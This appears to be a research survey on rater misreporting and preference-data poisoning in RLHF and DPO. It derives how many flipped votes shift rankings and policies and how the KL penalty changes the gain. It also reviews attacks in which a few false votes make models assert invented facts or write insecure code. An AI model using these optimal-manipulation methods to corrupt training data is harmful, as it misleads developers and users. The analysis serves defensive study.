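These counts are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. The two teams' removal counts differ on some datasets. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 5 removals for Chatbot Arena and 179 for WebDev Arena. The count of three flips is probably too high as well. Flipping the two losses that Huang and colleagues removed would help the losing model more than removing them did, so two flips should be enough if both teams fitted the same statistical model.

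Oyarhoseini and colleagues also measured damage to the whole ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. Thirty well-chosen flips lowered τ to 0.985 for Chatbot Arena and almost to 0 for tennis. They attribute the difference to the sparseness of the tennis data. Dataset size surely matters too, since thirty flips are 11% of the tennis matches but only 0.05% of the Arena votes.

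### How much of this is a near-tie?

A ranking can change easily because each vote has a large effect or because the leaders are almost level. In a balanced dataset of n votes on m evenly matched models, flipping one vote between two models changes the difference between their estimated scores by roughly 4(m − 1)/n. This is 0.0044 for Chatbot Arena and 0.0060 for MT-Bench, which has only six models. A single vote therefore has slightly more effect in MT-Bench, even though MT-Bench needed fifteen times as many flips to change the ranking, so the explanation must be the gap between the top two models. The three flips needed in the Arena correspond to a gap of about 0.013, or a 50.3% chance that the leader beats the runner-up. The 46 needed in MT-Bench correspond to a gap of about 0.27, or a 57% chance.

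The significance of such a gap depends on its standard error. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, c·H⁻¹c is both the leverage of a direct flip and the estimated variance of r(A) − r(B), so a direct flip moves this difference by the square of the difference's standard error. By the same rough calculation, changing the gap between the leaders by one standard error takes about 15 flips in the Arena and 13 in MT-Bench. This puts the Arena leader at most 0.2 standard errors ahead and the MT-Bench leader about 3.5 ahead.

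An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this reading. They removed a random 1% of the Arena votes a hundred times, and the top model kept its place in 77 of the trials. With 0.1% removed, it kept its place in 97%. Removing a random fraction α of the votes typically shifts the estimated difference between two models by about √α standard errors, so both results imply a lead of 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors, which is too small to establish which preview was better. In the other eight datasets they tested, the leader kept its place in every trial with a random 1% removed.

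Near-ties do not fully explain why so few votes can change a ranking. When Huang and colleagues deleted all the votes involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 removals instead of 2. With the second- to fifth-placed models removed, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the original votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which one model must overtake another with no overlap between their 95% confidence intervals. At the Arena boundary they tested, between ranks 22 and 23, this took 12 flips instead of one.

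Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions make MT-Bench more robust. They may well be right, because careless votes pull win rates towards 50% and so narrow the gaps between models. But a leaderboard with judges just as careful would still be easy to overturn if its top two models were equally good.

### From leaderboards to reward models

Neither leaderboard study trained a reward model, and reward learning differs from leaderboard ranking in several ways. The three decisive flips came from a search over every vote, whereas a real rater can falsify only their own labels, most of which have ordinary leverage. Oyarhoseini and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a rater's position, in which pairs arrive one at a time and the manipulator decides each result. Moving a chosen model across a rank boundary took about 74 such decisions on average, compared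 with 92 for an earlier rigging method.

In other respects, a reward model is more exposed than a leaderboard. For a leaderboard that estimates 64 scores from 57,477 votes, the average product of leverage and p(1 − p) is 63/57,477, or 0.11%. A linear reward model with 4,096 fixed features, fitted to the same number of comparisons without a penalty, would average 7.1%. Penalties and early stopping reduce this, but a reward model still has to learn many features from few examples each, so a rater who labels the rare cases can have far more leverage than any leaderboard voter.

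A tiny change in score can also have a more visible effect on a leaderboard than on a policy, because a leaderboard reports an order. With two responses, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the 0.013 shift that reorders the Arena's leaders would change each response's probability under a KL-regularized policy by only about a third of a percentage point.

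## How KL regularization changes the gain in the trained policy

At β = 0.02, the reward shift that reorders the Arena's leaders would change each response's probability by about 16 percentage points instead of a third of a point. How much a misreport changes the responses users see therefore depends heavily on the KL strength. But a weaker KL penalty doesn't always help the rater who misreports, and in some cases it eliminates the gain.

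### Two responses

With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives A with odds of exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). The fitted reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pooled win rate of A, so

P(A) = p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β)).

At β = 1 this equals p. At β = 0.1 the policy's odds of giving B are the pooled odds raised to the tenth power, so if the pool favours B by 54 to 46, the policy gives B about 83% of the time.

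Suppose a rater who provides 5% of the comparisons would honestly choose A in 70% of them but considers choosing it every time. If the other raters choose A 45% of the time, exaggerating raises the pooled rate for A from 46.25% to 47.75%. If they choose A 48% of the time, it raises the pooled rate from 49.1% to 50.6%.

| β | P(A), honest and exaggerating (others at 45%) | Rise (others at 45%) | Rise (others at 48%) |
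|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.492, 0.495 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.463, 0.478 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.425, 0.455 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.1 | 0.182, 0.289 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| 0.05 | 0.047, 0.142 | 0.095 | 0.290 |
| 0.02 | 0.001, 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.627 |
| 0.01 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.890 |

An honest rate of 70% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.85, so the rater's gain is 0.85 times the rise.

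When the others are at 45%, the rise in P(A) grows as β falls, peaks, and then disappears. A small increase in A's relative reward raises P(A) by P(A)(1 − P(A))/β times that increase. Lowering β increases 1/β, but it also shrinks P(A) towards zero because A's reward is still lower. Below a certain β, P(A) shrinks faster than 1/β grows. The peak comes when β is about 0.65 times the amount by which A's reward trails. Here that amount is about 0.12, so the rise peaks at 0.113, near β = 0.08.

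When the others are at 48%, exaggerating moves the pool past one half, so A wins only if the misreport is made. As β falls, the rise therefore approaches 1 and the gain approaches the full 0.85. This is the range where misreporting pays under a top-response policy, and the last column shows how gradually the KL-regularized policy approaches that policy's result.

Across many questions, β mostly changes which ones a misreport affects most and has little effect on the average gain. P(A) rises from 0 to 1 as the pooled rate does at every β, so a rater who considers every pooled rate equally likely expects nearly the same gain whatever β is. At β = 0.1, a small misreport has ten times the effect it has at β = 1 if the pool is evenly split, but only a hundredth of the effect if the pool favours B by 70 to 30. The effects at the two values of β are equal when about 41% or 59% of comparisons favour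 A. Above β = 1 the pattern reverses, and misreports have more effect on lopsided pairs. At β = 5, if only 1% of comparisons favour A, a small misreport has about four times the effect it has at β = 1, because the reward difference changes so quickly near unanimity.

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy and continue training, so the effective β may be smaller than the one in their settings. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds lead to the same policy as a single round at β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would thus give the rater in the first example a rise of 0.107 instead of 0.030. This calculation describes the policy that training would eventually reach. In the paper's experiments, the learned reward behaved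 as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β.

### A reference policy that rarely gives A

So far the reference policy has been neutral. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the general case as a sum:

log-odds of A under the policy = log-odds of A under the reference + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Suppose the reference policy gives A only 1% of the time (a log-odds of −4.6). At β = 1, with the others at 45%, exaggerating raises P(A) from 0.86% to 0.91%, a rise about a thirtieth as large as the earlier one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the same scaling for behaviours in general. Training changes a behaviour in proportion to the probability that the base model shows it times the probability that it doesn't, so training hardly changes a behaviour that the base model almost always or almost never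 shows.

A reference policy that gives A a low probability also raises the reward difference needed to make A more likely than B. The difference has to exceed 4.6β, which requires a pooled win rate of 99% at β = 1, 61% at β = 0.1 and 52% at β = 0.02. The rater who benefits most from exaggerating may then belong to the majority. If the others choose A 60% of the time and β = 0.1, the same rater with 5% of the data can raise P(A) from 0.42 to 0.57 by exaggerating. With a uniform reference, P(A) would already be 0.986, and exaggerating would add less than a percentage point. Agreeing with most other raters therefore doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate here, because the reference policy keeps P(A) low even when most raters prefer A.

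### The best vote with three or more responses

With more responses, raising one reward takes probability from all the others. If r(i) rises by a small amount ε, response i gains probability π_i(1 − π_i)ε/β, and every other response j loses π_iπ_jε/β. Let U be the rater's average utility under the current policy. Adding up the changes gives

change in U = π_i(u_i − U)·ε/β.

The rater therefore wants to raise the learned reward of responses they value more than the model's current average, and lower the reward of those they value less. This incentive is stronger for responses the model gives often.

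In the balanced case, where every pair appears equally often and the rewards are nearly equal, a vote for i over j raises r(i) and lowers r(j) by the same amount and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The rater therefore does better by voting for the response with the higher score π_i(u_i − U). The best report ranks the responses by this score, which can give a different order from the rater's real ranking.

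| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Score under policy 1 | 0.135 | −0.100 | −0.035 |
| Policy 2 (uniform) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Score under policy 2 | 0.167 | 0 | −0.167 |

Under policy 1 the rater's average utility is 0.70, so B is worse than average for them, and the model gives it half the time. C is much worse, but the model almost never gives it. Taking reward from B and giving it to C therefore raises the rater's utility, and burying B pays. Under the uniform policy the scores follow the utilities and the rater should vote honestly. (Policy 1 is compatible with nearly equal rewards. With a uniform reference and β = 0.05, it requires A's reward to be 0.005 below B's and C's to be 0.115 below.)

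The rule also covers the opposite tactic, voting for a second choice over the favourite. Suppose the model outputs the favourite, A, 2% of the time and B and C 49% each. The scores are 0.015 for A, 0.115 for B and −0.130 for C. The rater should vote for B over A, because A is too rare for extra reward to raise its probability much.

A large enough β makes honest reporting optimal if the reference policy is uniform, because the trained policy approaches the reference and the scores align with the utilities. If the reference resembles policy 1, burying B still produces a gain at every large β, but the gain shrinks in proportion to 1/β.

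In the medical example, a rater with 5% of the data buries the heavily hedged answer below the refusal. With a uniform reference policy and utilities of 2, 1 and 0, burying changes the rater's utility by −0.006 at β = 1, 0.023 at β = 0.5, 0.18 at β = 0.1 and 0.56 at β = 0.02. It breaks even at about β = 0.8, and the gain approaches 1, its value under a top-response policy, as β approaches 0.

In this example, the balanced rule gives the wrong recommendation at β = 1. The scores are −0.152 for the hedged answer and −0.139 for the refusal, so the rule narrowly recommends burying, which slightly reduces utility. The refusal is far behind the other two responses, and its reward rises by more (0.104) than the hedged answer's falls (0.090), while the direct answer's reward also drops slightly. Calculating the exact change in utility requires the Hessian as well as the scores.

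### What a reward penalty can and cannot do

In the balanced case, with m responses and N comparisons for each pair, a reward penalty ρ multiplies all reward differences, and every shift that a misreport causes, by about mN/(mN + 4ρ). This doesn't change the order of the responses, and a top-response policy depends only on that order, so a rater who can change the winner without the penalty can change it with the penalty using the same false votes.

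Under a KL-regularized policy only r/β matters, so shrinking the rewards has the same effect as raising β. This can help or hurt the rater, depending on whether β is below or above the value at which the gain peaks. In the first example at β = 0.02, A was so far behind that exaggerating raised its probability by only 0.010. A penalty heavy enough to cut the rewards to a quarter of their size is equivalent to β = 0.08, where exaggerating raises A's probability by 0.112. The penalty makes the misreport about eleven times as effective because it leaves A less far behind.

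When some responses appear in few comparisons, a penalty can change which response ranks first. Suppose A has won 9 of 10 comparisons with C, and B has won 800 of 1,000 with C. With C's reward fixed at zero and no penalty, A has a reward of 2.20 and B has 1.39. With ρ = 1, A falls to 1.24 and B only to 1.38, so B ranks first. If all ten comparisons between A and C came from one rater, the penalty has removed most of that rater's influence. In real data, most responses appear in few comparisons, so the argument for a penalty is stronger than it appears in the balanced case.

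Yang, Xu and Lai separately bound two effects of a quadratic penalty in DPO. The penalty adds curvature to the loss, which limits how far false labels can push the policy, but it also pulls the policy away from the one that clean labels would have produced.

### Unanimous labels

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty can fail to keep the policy near the reference. If A always beats B, the fitted reward difference is infinite. It remains infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy never gives B, no matter how large β is. More generally, the KL penalty constrains the policy less as the labels get closer to unanimous.

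This can happen even when real preferences aren't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A and the data contain three comparisons, all three favour A about half the time. With one label per pair, which is typical of preference datasets, every pair is unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a three-response policy with DPO on a single comparison of each pair, in which one response won both of its comparisons. At every KL strength they tried, the trained policy always gave that response. They note that the opposite case is probably more common in real data, where a response that appears once or twice and never wins gets a probability of zero. A single false vote against a response that nobody else has compared could therefore reduce its probability to zero.

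This changes how much a rater who labels a pair alone can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the rater compares A and B ten times and honestly chooses A seven times. At β = 5, the policy trained on the honest labels gives A a probability of 0.54, close to the reference. If the rater always chooses A, the probability goes to 1. The rise is 0.46, compared with 0.30 at β = 1 and almost nothing at β = 0.1, where the honest labels would already have made A nearly certain. A stronger KL penalty therefore increases this rater's gain from exaggerating, because the penalty restrains the policy only when the labels are mixed.

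A reward penalty corrects this quite well. With ρ = 1, the exaggerated labels give a reward difference of 2.1 instead of infinity, and the rise at β = 5 falls from 0.46 to 0.07. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reward-model training has similar protection in practice, because regularized reward models underfit unanimous labels, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

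Their own remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithm of the odds with the win rate itself. With two responses and a uniform reference, the policy becomes

P(A) = σ((p − ½)/β),

so even unanimous labels produce only a limited departure. The rater who labels the pair alone could raise P(A) from 0.510 to 0.525 at β = 5. Near an even split, IPO at a given β behaves like standard training at 4β, so it dampens small misreports as well. It doesn't change which of two responses wins, however. As β approaches zero, a misreport that carries the pool past one half still changes the response every user gets.

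### How many false comparisons it takes to reach a target policy

The gain calculations give the effect of a particular misreport. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a target policy and studies how many new comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset for training to produce a policy close to it. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the whole setup and can find a pair of responses with any difference in features.

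The simplest version starts with no other data, a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and a penalty ρ on the weights. Suppose the attacker submits n identical comparisons, and under the target weights ω the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by z. Each comparison pulls on the weights with strength 1 − σ(z), and the penalty pulls back. The two balance when

n·z/(1 + e^z) = ρ‖ω‖².

The function on the left is the same one that gave the gain from exaggerating, and it reaches its maximum of 0.278 at z = 1.278. If z is small, the comparison barely concerns the weights in question, and if z is large, the model already predicts the result and changes little. The attacker therefore does best with z = 1.278 and needs about ρ‖ω‖²/0.278 comparisons.

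Suppose the policy is log-linear in the same features and the target's parameters lie at distance D from the reference's. The required reward weights then have length βD, because a smaller β amplifies rewards, so reward-model training takes about ρβ²D²/0.278 comparisons. Nika and colleagues also bound the number of comparisons needed when the dataset already contains honest ones, and one part of that bound grows with β² times the squared KL divergence between the target and the reference.

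For DPO, their penalty applies directly to the policy's parameters, and the number of comparisons is about ρD²/0.278, which does not depend on β. At D = 10, ρ = 1 and β = 0.1, the number is 360 for DPO and 4 for reward-model training.

The factor of 1/β² comes entirely from whether the penalty is on the policy's parameters or on the reward weights, so it is not a strong argument for DPO. A penalty of ρ on the policy's parameters is equivalent to a penalty of ρ/β² on the reward weights. A developer who matched the two penalties in this way would find no difference in this example.

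Nika and colleagues conclude from their comparison theorem that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to reward-model training as the target moves further from the reference. In the version without other data, the ratio is 1/β² at any distance. Distance matters when the dataset already contains honest comparisons, but the lower bound for DPO is then informative only if ρD²/0.278 exceeds the number of existing comparisons. With 50,000 comparisons and ρ = 1, D would have to exceed 118, which allows the log-odds between two responses to change by more than 200. They acknowledge the condition and argue that targets are often far from the reference. For datasets of ordinary size and a penalty that doesn't grow with them, this condition seems too demanding for the theorem to settle which method is safer.

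A rater is also in a weaker position than this attacker, because raters label the pairs they receive and few of those will have the ideal difference in features. These numbers are therefore better read as the minimum effort that could succeed than as an estimate of what a real rater would need.

### When DPO and reward-model training differ

The β calculations above also apply to DPO if every response has a free parameter and the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO is then equivalent to learning a reward and optimizing it with KL regularization, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

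DPO and reward-model training have the same optimal policy, even when the reference favours B so strongly that this policy still prefers B although raters prefer A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the equivalence fails in this case, because DPO rewards a policy for improving on the reference and may leave it preferring the wrong response. DPO can do this, but their own formula for the log-odds shows that the optimal policy under reward-model training prefers the same wrong response by the same margin. They also argue that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves, so training can stall before reaching the optimum, which could matter in practice. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses the reference rarely gives. The formulas are therefore likely to be less reliable under DPO for a rater whose favourite is one of those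 responses.

The methods really do separate when the models are too simple to represent the ideal solution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the cases for unlimited data, scoring each final policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
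| Policy cannot | Reward-model training at least as good | Either can win |

In the last cell they are again equal if the two models can represent exactly the same reward differences. Shi and colleagues tested the pattern with GPT-2 Large, a small language model with 774 million parameters. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the theory.

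The lower-left cell matters most for misreporting, because there the outcome of DPO depends on which pairs people compare and how often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the reward function closest to the true rewards among those the policy can express, with closeness measured on each pair and weighted by how often that pair is compared. If the policy can't express the true rewards, changing these weights changes which reward function DPO fits.

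Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter θ. The policy gives these responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. All the labels are honest samples from the Bradley–Terry model. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ because the first usually beats the third. The trained policy gives the first response more often than the second and has a lower average reward than before training.

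With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, DPO lowers θ, as it should. It starts to raise θ once the first and third responses are compared about 3.65 times as often as each of the other two pairs. If the developer has 100 comparisons of each pair, a rater who prefers the first response could reach that ratio by adding about 265 honest comparisons of the first and third. A reward model with three free rewards would recover the true values whatever the counts, and the next stage of training would then lower θ. So in this case a rater can manipulate DPO without any false labels, and reward-model training would resist the same manipulation. The example is deliberately extreme, since a language model has far more than one parameter, but no language model can adjust every response's probability independently either.

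With limited data, DPO can also have a larger error than a separately fitted reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model fitted with a limit on the number of features it uses has a squared error of order k·log(d)/n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because its policy also has to account for how the reward of a finished response bears on each earlier word, which makes it depend on all the features. Fewer effective parameters should also mean less leverage for the typical label. The practical advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that real reward models can work with 4% to 8% of their features, which with 4,096 features makes k·log(d) roughly 35% to 60% of d, ignoring constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models did predict preferences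 better than DPO when data were scarce.

Differences between DPO and reinforcement learning can depend on how far training goes. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimizes against a reward model, on Anthropic's HH data. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference, it kept improving at predicting held-out preferences, but its responses' win rate against the reference's responses peaked and then fell. With GRPO, the learned reward and the win rate rose together. At small KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO at the same divergence. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, cites a comparison on HH data in which GPT-4 preferred the reinforcement-learning model's responses to DPO's. The survey attributes such gaps to the difference between the responses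 in the dataset and those the model writes.

He and colleagues give the same explanation, which bears on which responses a false label affects. DPO applies a label only to the two responses that the rater saw, and the label affects other responses through shared parameters. In reward-model training, the reward model also scores responses that no rater has compared, and training then optimizes the policy directly for those scores. A false label that raises the reward for some feature can therefore keep benefiting the rater as the policy produces new responses with more of that feature. The reward model is also least reliable on such responses, so the rater has less control over their scores.

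## What label-flipping experiments show in trained models

The formulas so far describe the minimum of a loss, which a trained language model may not reach. To test how false labels affect trained models, researchers reverse or add labels in an existing preference dataset, then compare a model trained on the altered data with one trained on the original.

Label-flipping experiments show how much influence a set of labels has, but they don't directly measure the gain from misreporting. To promote a response, an experimenter typically reverses comparisons that the response lost. A rater who preferred that response would have voted for it anyway, so the reversed labels would be honest coming from them. Only part of the measured influence therefore requires lying.

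### Random and deliberate flips compared

Yang and colleagues, who proposed discarding the pairs with the largest feature differences, also compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip. They trained a log-linear DPO policy with β = 1 on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a Reddit dataset. The features came from a small frozen language model, so training adjusted only 384 weights. Each attack flipped 48,000 labels, or 30%. The table shows each attacked policy's KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, computed across 100 candidate responses per prompt and averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts.

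| Labels flipped | KL from the clean policy |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 0.041 |
| The 30% of pairs with the largest feature differences | 0.155 |
| 30% selected to push the policy towards a target | 0.289 |

With the same number of flips, the targeted attack produced seven times the divergence of the random one. The pooling formula helps explain why. Random flips of 30% turn a win rate of p into 0.3 + 0.4p, which moves every win rate 60% of the way to one half and so weakens the learned preferences without reversing them. Unless the win rates are lopsided, the reward differences also shrink by about 60%, and the policy moves 60% of the way back to the reference, roughly as if β had been raised from 1 to 2.5.

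The targeted flips all pushed in one direction, toward a target that mirrored the clean policy across the reference. The attacked policy ended up three quarters as far from the clean policy as the target was. If KL grows with the square of the distance between weights, the random flips should have produced 0.16 times the divergence of the targeted ones. The measured ratio is 0.14, so the simple account fits well here.

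An attacker has an advantage over random flipping partly because an attacker can avoid wasting flips. In 35,256 of the pairs, the two responses had identical features, probably because a long post used up the 256 tokens that the language model could read. Flipping those labels does nothing. Random flips land on these pairs as often as on any others, but an attacker can use all 48,000 flips on the remaining pairs, which reverses 38% of their labels.

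Feature distance is only a rough guide to which flips matter. The 30% of pairs with the largest distances included just 42% of the targeted flips. When the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs, removing them reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, but under the targeted attack, removing them increased it from 0.289 to 0.335.

Yang and colleagues also tested a published correction for random flips, which amplifies the signal remaining in the labels by a factor of 2.5 at this flip rate. It reduced the divergence caused by random flips to 0.010 but raised the divergence caused by targeted flips to 1.079, because it amplified the false signal as well. A developer who mistakes deliberate flips for accidental ones could therefore make the damage almost four times as large.

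### Smaller numbers of flips

Thirty percent is far more than one rater usually supplies, and Yang and colleagues call it a stress test. They also ran the targeted attack at lower rates on 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, Anthropic's HH data and the AI-labeled UltraFeedback dataset. In these runs, they measured divergence over only the two responses in each held-out comparison.

Each figure in brackets below is the change in probability from an even split, in percentage points, that would produce the corresponding divergence. The last column shows what the pooling formula predicts for a single evenly split pair, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, if every flip favours the same response.

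| Labels flipped | SHP | HH | UltraFeedback | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 (9) | 0.015 (9) | 0.010 (7) | 5 |
| 10% | 0.035 (13) | 0.034 (13) | 0.024 (11) | 10 |
| 20% | 0.076 (19) | 0.083 (20) | 0.049 (15) | 20 |
| 30% | 0.110 (22) | 0.120 (23) | 0.071 (18) | 30 |

Although the formula describes only one pair, it predicts the size of the effect to within a factor of two. It underestimates the effect when 5% of labels are flipped and overestimates it at 30%. The attack flips the most useful labels first, so later flips add less. The attack also has a fixed target, and by 30% the false labels nearly make that target the best fit.

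A quadratic penalty on the weights helped only against the larger attacks. At 5%, the penalty itself moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did (on SHP, the divergence was 0.030 with the penalty and 0.015 without it). At 20% and above, it reduced the divergence on all three datasets. Against a single rater with a realistic share of the labels, this penalty would probably add more divergence than it removed. However, by this measure, any departure from the clean policy is damage, even one that improves the responses.

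Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, flipped seven of 50 SHP comparisons and retrained the policy. Measured by L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences in probability), the retrained policy was about 0.224 from the clean policy but only 0.012 from the target policy. They had chosen a target that seven flips could reach, so the result doesn't show that seven flips could produce every policy an attacker might want.

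They also prove conditions under which no small set of flips can succeed. Suppose one flip shifts the gradient by at most B. K flips can shift it by up to BK if the shifts all point the same way, but only by up to B√K if they point in unrelated directions. A hundred unrelated flips can therefore shift the gradient no further than ten aligned ones can. This makes a dataset with many near-copies of the same comparison easier to manipulate than a varied one of the same size.

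### Flips in fine-tuned models

A real reward model learns its features during training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), on HH data with between 0% and 50% of the labels randomly swapped. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

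In the free-reward model, randomly swapping 25% of the labels halves the reward difference between two almost evenly matched responses. If one response originally won 95% of the time, swapping 15% is enough. DeBERTa's reward difference halves at a swap rate within this range. Gemma's halves at a rate above 25%, which the formula doesn't allow for any win rate. Larger models may be less affected by random errors than the formula suggests, but the evidence is limited because there were only three training runs and the standard error is 3 points.

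Accuracy hardly changed. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels were flipped and was still above 61% at 30%. This fits the theory, since random flips shrink reward differences without systematically reordering responses. A developer who monitors only accuracy would therefore miss a large loss of signal. The HH labels were also noisy before any were flipped. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the data, they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time.

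Wu's other result contradicts the theory. With 30% of labels swapped, swapping the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. In a linear reward model, swapping the largest-margin pairs should do more damage. If reward differences follow a normal distribution, the 30% of pairs with the largest margins supply more than half of the evidence about the reward's direction, and the 30% with the smallest margins supply less than a tenth. The leaderboard studies are consistent with the theory, since unexpected wins by weak models moved the scores most.

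Wu suggests that close pairs disproportionately affect what the reward model learns. The pattern appeared in both models and may hold for networks that learn their own features. Until other researchers test it, applying the theory's ranking of pairs by influence seems safer with fixed features than with a fine-tuned model.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also studied flips whose probability depends on the pair. It reports that accuracy dropped sharply as the flip rate rose, with the largest drops for DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. Together with Wu's result, this suggests that the pattern of false labels matters at least as much as their number.

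Random flips seem to leave much usable information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped labels among 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters at β = 0.01. Even with 30% of labels flipped, a version of DPO that gives less weight to doubtful labels had win rates of 53% to 55% against ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. The two models differ in training method as well as labels, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the flips.

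None of these experiments tests the predictions about β. Yang and colleagues used β = 1 and the Qwen experiment used 0.01, but the models, data and flips also differed. Wu's test of best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, comes closest. A larger N optimizes the reward harder, much as a smaller β does. With half the labels swapped, increasing N to 64 brought essentially no improvement in the clean reward model's scores, although the corrupted model's scores kept rising. Because random swaps aren't chosen to benefit any rater, this doesn't show whether a rater's gain would peak at an intermediate β.

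In their attack paper, Yang and colleagues give a theoretical lower bound of ‖g‖/(2β) on the number of flips an attack needs, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy. They note that a smaller β weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed g. But apart from the penalty term, g also contains a factor of β, which cancels the β in the denominator. The bound is therefore weak evidence that a small β protects DPO.

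### Votes from a single user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a more ordinary participant, a chatbot user who can write prompts and vote on the model's responses but cannot edit them or see anyone else's data. The simulated user upvoted false statements. Most of the experiments used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and KTO, a training method that learns from votes on single responses instead of pairs.

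With 200 such votes among 2,000 training examples, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on how the user worded the prompts. The rate before training was 5%. In an experiment with false financial news, 100 false votes raised the rate from 34% to 73%, even among 10,000 ordinary examples. The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the dataset.

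This is consistent with the theory, in which only the share of relevant comparisons matters. Ordinary feedback contains almost nothing about an invented animal, so the user supplies nearly all the relevant data. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that most clean examples push the model in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the false ones. A very active user could also realistically cast a hundred votes.

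The effects were much less consistent when the model had to write its own answer. With 200 false votes in 2,000 examples, it wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions but made no false claims about the animal or the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes in 10,000 examples, these claims appeared in 16% of answers. We would expect this from the KL formula, since a model is more likely to write careless code unprompted than to describe an animal it has never encountered.

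DPO was apparently much less affected than KTO. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for DPO on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended answers. They call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. Most of the evidence that one user can change a model therefore comes from KTO, which is outside the Bradley–Terry framework. Hillel and colleagues also tested only open-weight models, and commercial developers may filter votes before training on them.

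### The 2024 experiments

Earlier studies established that flipping a small fraction of labels can be enough to manipulate a reward model. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model from LLaMA-7B on about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two responses were. They tried to raise the lowest-reward response above all the others, and succeeded completely after flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90. The model's test accuracy barely fell.

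They attribute this to the same responses appearing many times in the dataset. Flips on near-identical responses push the reward in the same direction, so their effects add up. The result also fits the theory about share, because 0.3% of the dataset can be a large share of the comparisons that involve one response. The language-model result comes from a single training run, so the 0.3% figure is better evidence about that dataset than about reward models in general. In simulated robot-control tasks, flipping 10% of the labels gave success rates from just over 50% to about 90%, depending on the task.

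Wu and colleagues also trained policies on the corrupted rewards. The policy gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. These increases are far larger than the 7 to 9 points in the later DPO experiments with 5% flipped. Those experiments tried to reverse the whole policy, while this one promoted a single response, which requires influencing far fewer comparisons.

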